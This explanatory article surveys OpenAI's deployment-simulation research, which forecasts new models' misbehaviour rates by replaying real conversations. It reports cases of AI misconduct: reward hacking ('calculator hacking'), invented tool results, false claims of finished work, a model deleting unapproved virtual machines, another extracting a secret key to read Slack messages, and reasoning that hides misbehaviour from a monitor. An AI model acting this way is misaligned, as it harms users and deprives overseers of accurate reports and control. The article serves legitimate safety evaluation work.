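*Deployment simulation* re-runs real past conversations with a new model. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, deletes everything after each chosen message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grader, another language model with written instructions, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If it flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is that GPT-5.4 will produce 25 hateful replies per 100,000 after release.

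An automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't tracking yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and then freezes the grader's instructions. After release, it runs the same grader on GPT-5.4's real replies.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others cover dishonest or unhelpful behavior, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background.

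Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

Failures in a deployment simulation are about as close to natural ones as a pre-release test can produce, because nobody is trying to make the model fail. The main difference is that no user sees or responds to the model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

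### Random prompts and selected prompts

The first comparison was with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods use real users' words, so the comparison shows the effect of selecting prompts but does not test artificial ones.

Each case below is one kind of harmful content at one of three releases. A forecast was right if the real rate rose or fell as predicted.

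| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Selected prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation predicted the large changes much better than the selected prompts did, but three of the selected prompts' six misses involved extremism. For example, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but neither model gave an unsafe answer to any of the selected prompts on extremism, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 changes right and the selected prompts got 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

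Two more of the misses involve help with violent crime, and one shows the danger of selection more clearly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the selected prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The newer model may have become worse at handling the few requests that had caused trouble before while improving on the many others.

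Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release that Williams and colleagues forecast without having seen the results. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and the selected prompts predicted two. The researchers first filed their forecasts just before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulator and filed new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

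A model fails far more often on selected prompts than in ordinary use, so forecasting its real failure rate from them requires a conversion. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on the selected prompts to their real rates. On GPT-5.4, simulation scored better than this method in six of nine categories. In one of the six, help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the selected prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. However, a line fitted to three points is unreliable, so this method was not hard to beat. The researchers also corrected an error in the method after seeing the results, and they caution against treating the final comparison as confirmatory.

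### Simulation and last year's rates

A developer could also skip testing and assume the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This prediction was harder to improve on. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
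| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to scoring each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts. By this score, simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The results therefore did not support their main hypothesis, that simulation would be more accurate. Simulation had done better in an earlier version of the analysis, partly because someone had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7.

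The paper emphasises the 11 categories in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of them, but this subset favours simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was off by at least 1.5-fold. Simulation had the smaller error in only three of the other nine categories. Large changes matter most, but a developer can't know before release which categories will have them.

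The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 when simulation is used as the forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used instead. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

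Simulation can still warn of a change, which old rates cannot. It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it also gave false warnings. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by at least 1.5-fold. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in the other three (the last three in the table).

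Comparing two simulations can remove some of these false warnings. Simulating GPT-5.2 itself gave a harassment rate of 37.6, well below the actual 56.0, and simulating GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. The two simulated rates suggest almost no change between the models, which is closer to what happened than the large improvement suggested by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate. The correction works if the simulator distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

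### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied. They found the behaviour when they later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it before the release.

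Yet the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of three.

The researchers split each such error into two parts to find its source. First they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Apart from chance, any difference between the resulting failure rate and its actual rate must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that don't work as they do in ChatGPT. Then they compared the resulting rate with GPT-5.4's rate on messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment is the same in both, so the difference comes from the conversations.

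The two errors multiply. If the environment halves the rate of some failure and the older conversations raise it 1.5-fold, the forecast will be 0.75 times the actual rate, because the errors partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking.

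This is fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated their simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. But the GPT-5 models they studied were released months apart and did broadly similar things. A model with new abilities could attract new kinds of requests, which might make the error from using old conversations much larger.

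Conversations also change while a single model is in use. The typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during this time. The researchers sampled from a long period to get variety, but now think the most recent conversations might work better.

### Does a replayed conversation look like a test?

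A replayed conversation begins with a real user's words, so it should contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming (reasoning about oversight).

| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
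|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could recognise nearly every ordinary test, often from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also mistook real conversations for tests, including some in which users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

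The simulation in this table was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A newer model has to continue from replies in another model's style, and it may also be using simulated tools. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra in internal coding work is a harder test. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so the gap between them and Astra may be partly because Astra comments on tests more often in general. Measuring how often Astra does so in real coding work would help show how much of the gap is due to the simulation.

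### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because an agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests, and its next step depends on the results. The files and services it used may have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent repeats a command from the original session, for example, the simulator can return the original result.

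They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw one real and one simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra materials, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The staged coding audits described earlier reached only 32.8%, but they used a different judge and also simulated the user's side of the session.

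In later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 42%. The judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol instead of a system based on GPT-5.4, and the new judge may simply be better at spotting simulated results.

### Forecasts for newer models

OpenAI now includes these simulations in the reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much harmful content in ChatGPT as GPT-5.5, and would make about 30% fewer false claims of having finished work. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, however, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a user would strongly object to. In one real session, a user approved deleting three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

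Monitoring of real coding work at OpenAI showed an increase of similar size, which supports the coding forecast. The chat forecasts have a weaker record. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulator so much afterwards that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. One of the method's main attractions is that its forecasts can be checked, but this requires keeping the old simulator and grader.

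The simulation of GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 severe cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. Astra had never gone beyond the authorised target in the staged test based on the Hugging Face incident, but the simulation showed a low rate of severe cases in ordinary work. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

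The drop from 73 to 34 may also overstate the improvement. The monitor detects misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. The monitor may therefore have failed to detect some of Astra's misbehaviour.

### Checking OpenAI's figures

In all of this research, OpenAI studied its own products with its own graders. The grader in the main study was GPT-5 Thinking, which is closely related to the models it graded. Williams and colleagues had validated the grader's instructions for earlier reports, but they acknowledge that the grader may be imperfect.

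Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results in both the simulation and real use, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. A good match therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag. To learn how often the model misbehaves, people would have to check a random sample of conversations, including ones the grader passed.

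Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who work inside the company could in principle recheck the grader on real conversations.

Another option is to replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting failure rates with real ChatGPT rates.

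The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. Old conversations can also reveal a new model's failures. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

The main paper includes a similar experiment with three of the five models, and its figures are somewhat better.

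| | Main paper | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Average error for misaligned conduct | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, if the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. If they are right, the method's accuracy depends noticeably on which models are tested, and an auditor who applies it to another company's model should expect errors at least as large as those in the right-hand column. They report an average error across all categories of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

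Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misstating tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. The 37-fold figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold error in the table, because these six make up most of the eight categories of misaligned conduct. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the gap. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are less common than in OpenAI's coding tool, so WildChat might predict an agent's failures in the coding tool even less accurately.

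### A surprising agreement with synthetic audits

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with published scores from staged audits run with Petri, the Anthropic tool that Kissane and colleagues also used.

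The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on the 11 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Moving one model by two places would make the rankings identical. One ranking comes from wholly artificial audits aimed at deception and resistance to oversight, and the other comes from short, old and mostly harmless chats, 3% of which contain only a greeting.

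Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may show a model's general tendency to behave well, which also determines how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as going along with bad requests or making things up, so both methods measure much the same thing.

The GPT-5.6 results are evidence against the first explanation as a general rule. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol was about equal on harmful content in simulated chats and better on some kinds of dishonesty, but it overstepped its permissions more often in coding work, which a ranking based on chats would not have shown. These results cover only one pair of models from one developer, and the coding work was not a Petri audit.

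The second explanation is more plausible, and researchers could test it by using the Petri scores to rank the models twice, once on ordinary faults and once on attempts to deceive or escape oversight. If the WildChat results matched only the ranking on ordinary faults, the second explanation would be right. If they matched both rankings equally well, researchers would still have to rule out the models' general quality as the cause, much as Taori and colleagues had to subtract ordinary accuracy before they could measure robustness.

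A simpler possibility is that both scores mainly reflect when a model came out. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in the two sets of scores, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank newer models above older ones. They also had to use release dates to infer the names of some models in the Petri results. Comparing models released at about the same time would show how much of the agreement is not due to release date.

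The choice of judge seems a smaller concern. An OpenAI model graded the WildChat answers and might have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The agreement between the WildChat ranking and the one based on Anthropic's tool is more reassuring, since a strong bias towards OpenAI's models would probably have made the two differ.

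The 0.973 doesn't mean that either method predicts real failure rates this well. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each kind of misbehaviour, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. WildChat results therefore matched a synthetic audit of different behaviour more closely than they matched the real rates of the behaviour being measured. This is probably partly because five models from one company are harder to tell apart than 11 from several, and single categories are noisier than an overall score. But a developer deciding whether to release its next version has to make the harder comparison, among its own models.

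### Rare and unknown failures

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If a chatbot answered a billion messages a day, its users would encounter that failure 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest importance weighting, which means sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. This would not help with failures that arise only when people use a new ability, because conversations from before the ability existed contain no such uses.

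An audit can also miss failures that are present in its sample. Williams and colleagues predicted that any new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4 would appear in at most about one in 35,000 replies, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any failure that appeared at least ten times, but their only evidence for this is that it detected calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

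Users' reactions can help identify failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was becoming more upset, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, without a list of failures to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

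One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish a job in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help until the user told it to stop.

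If violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, a worsening mood is a useful clue, but relying on it would miss most violations. For example, if the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, those conversations would account for only about 18% of the ones with violations. The user's mood also may not worsen when the harm falls on someone else. In one case, ChatGPT helped write a message asking another person for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The search found it only because the user's messages mentioned distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

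More capable models were better at this task, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. Sheahan measured this on a test set with an unusually high share of bad conversations, some of them from red-teaming, so the false alarm rate is probably worse in ordinary traffic than on the test set.

Once OpenAI has found a new kind of failure this way, it can write instructions for a grader and count the failure in the next simulation. Some failures will be hard to count because the simulation stops after one reply. The Excel macro may look reasonable until the user runs it, and repeated offers of help become annoying only over many turns. To catch the macro before release, the grader would have to detect that the request was ambiguous, or the simulation would have to run the code on a copy of the user's spreadsheet. The main study left out conversations with attached files, so it usually would not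 have had the spreadsheet.
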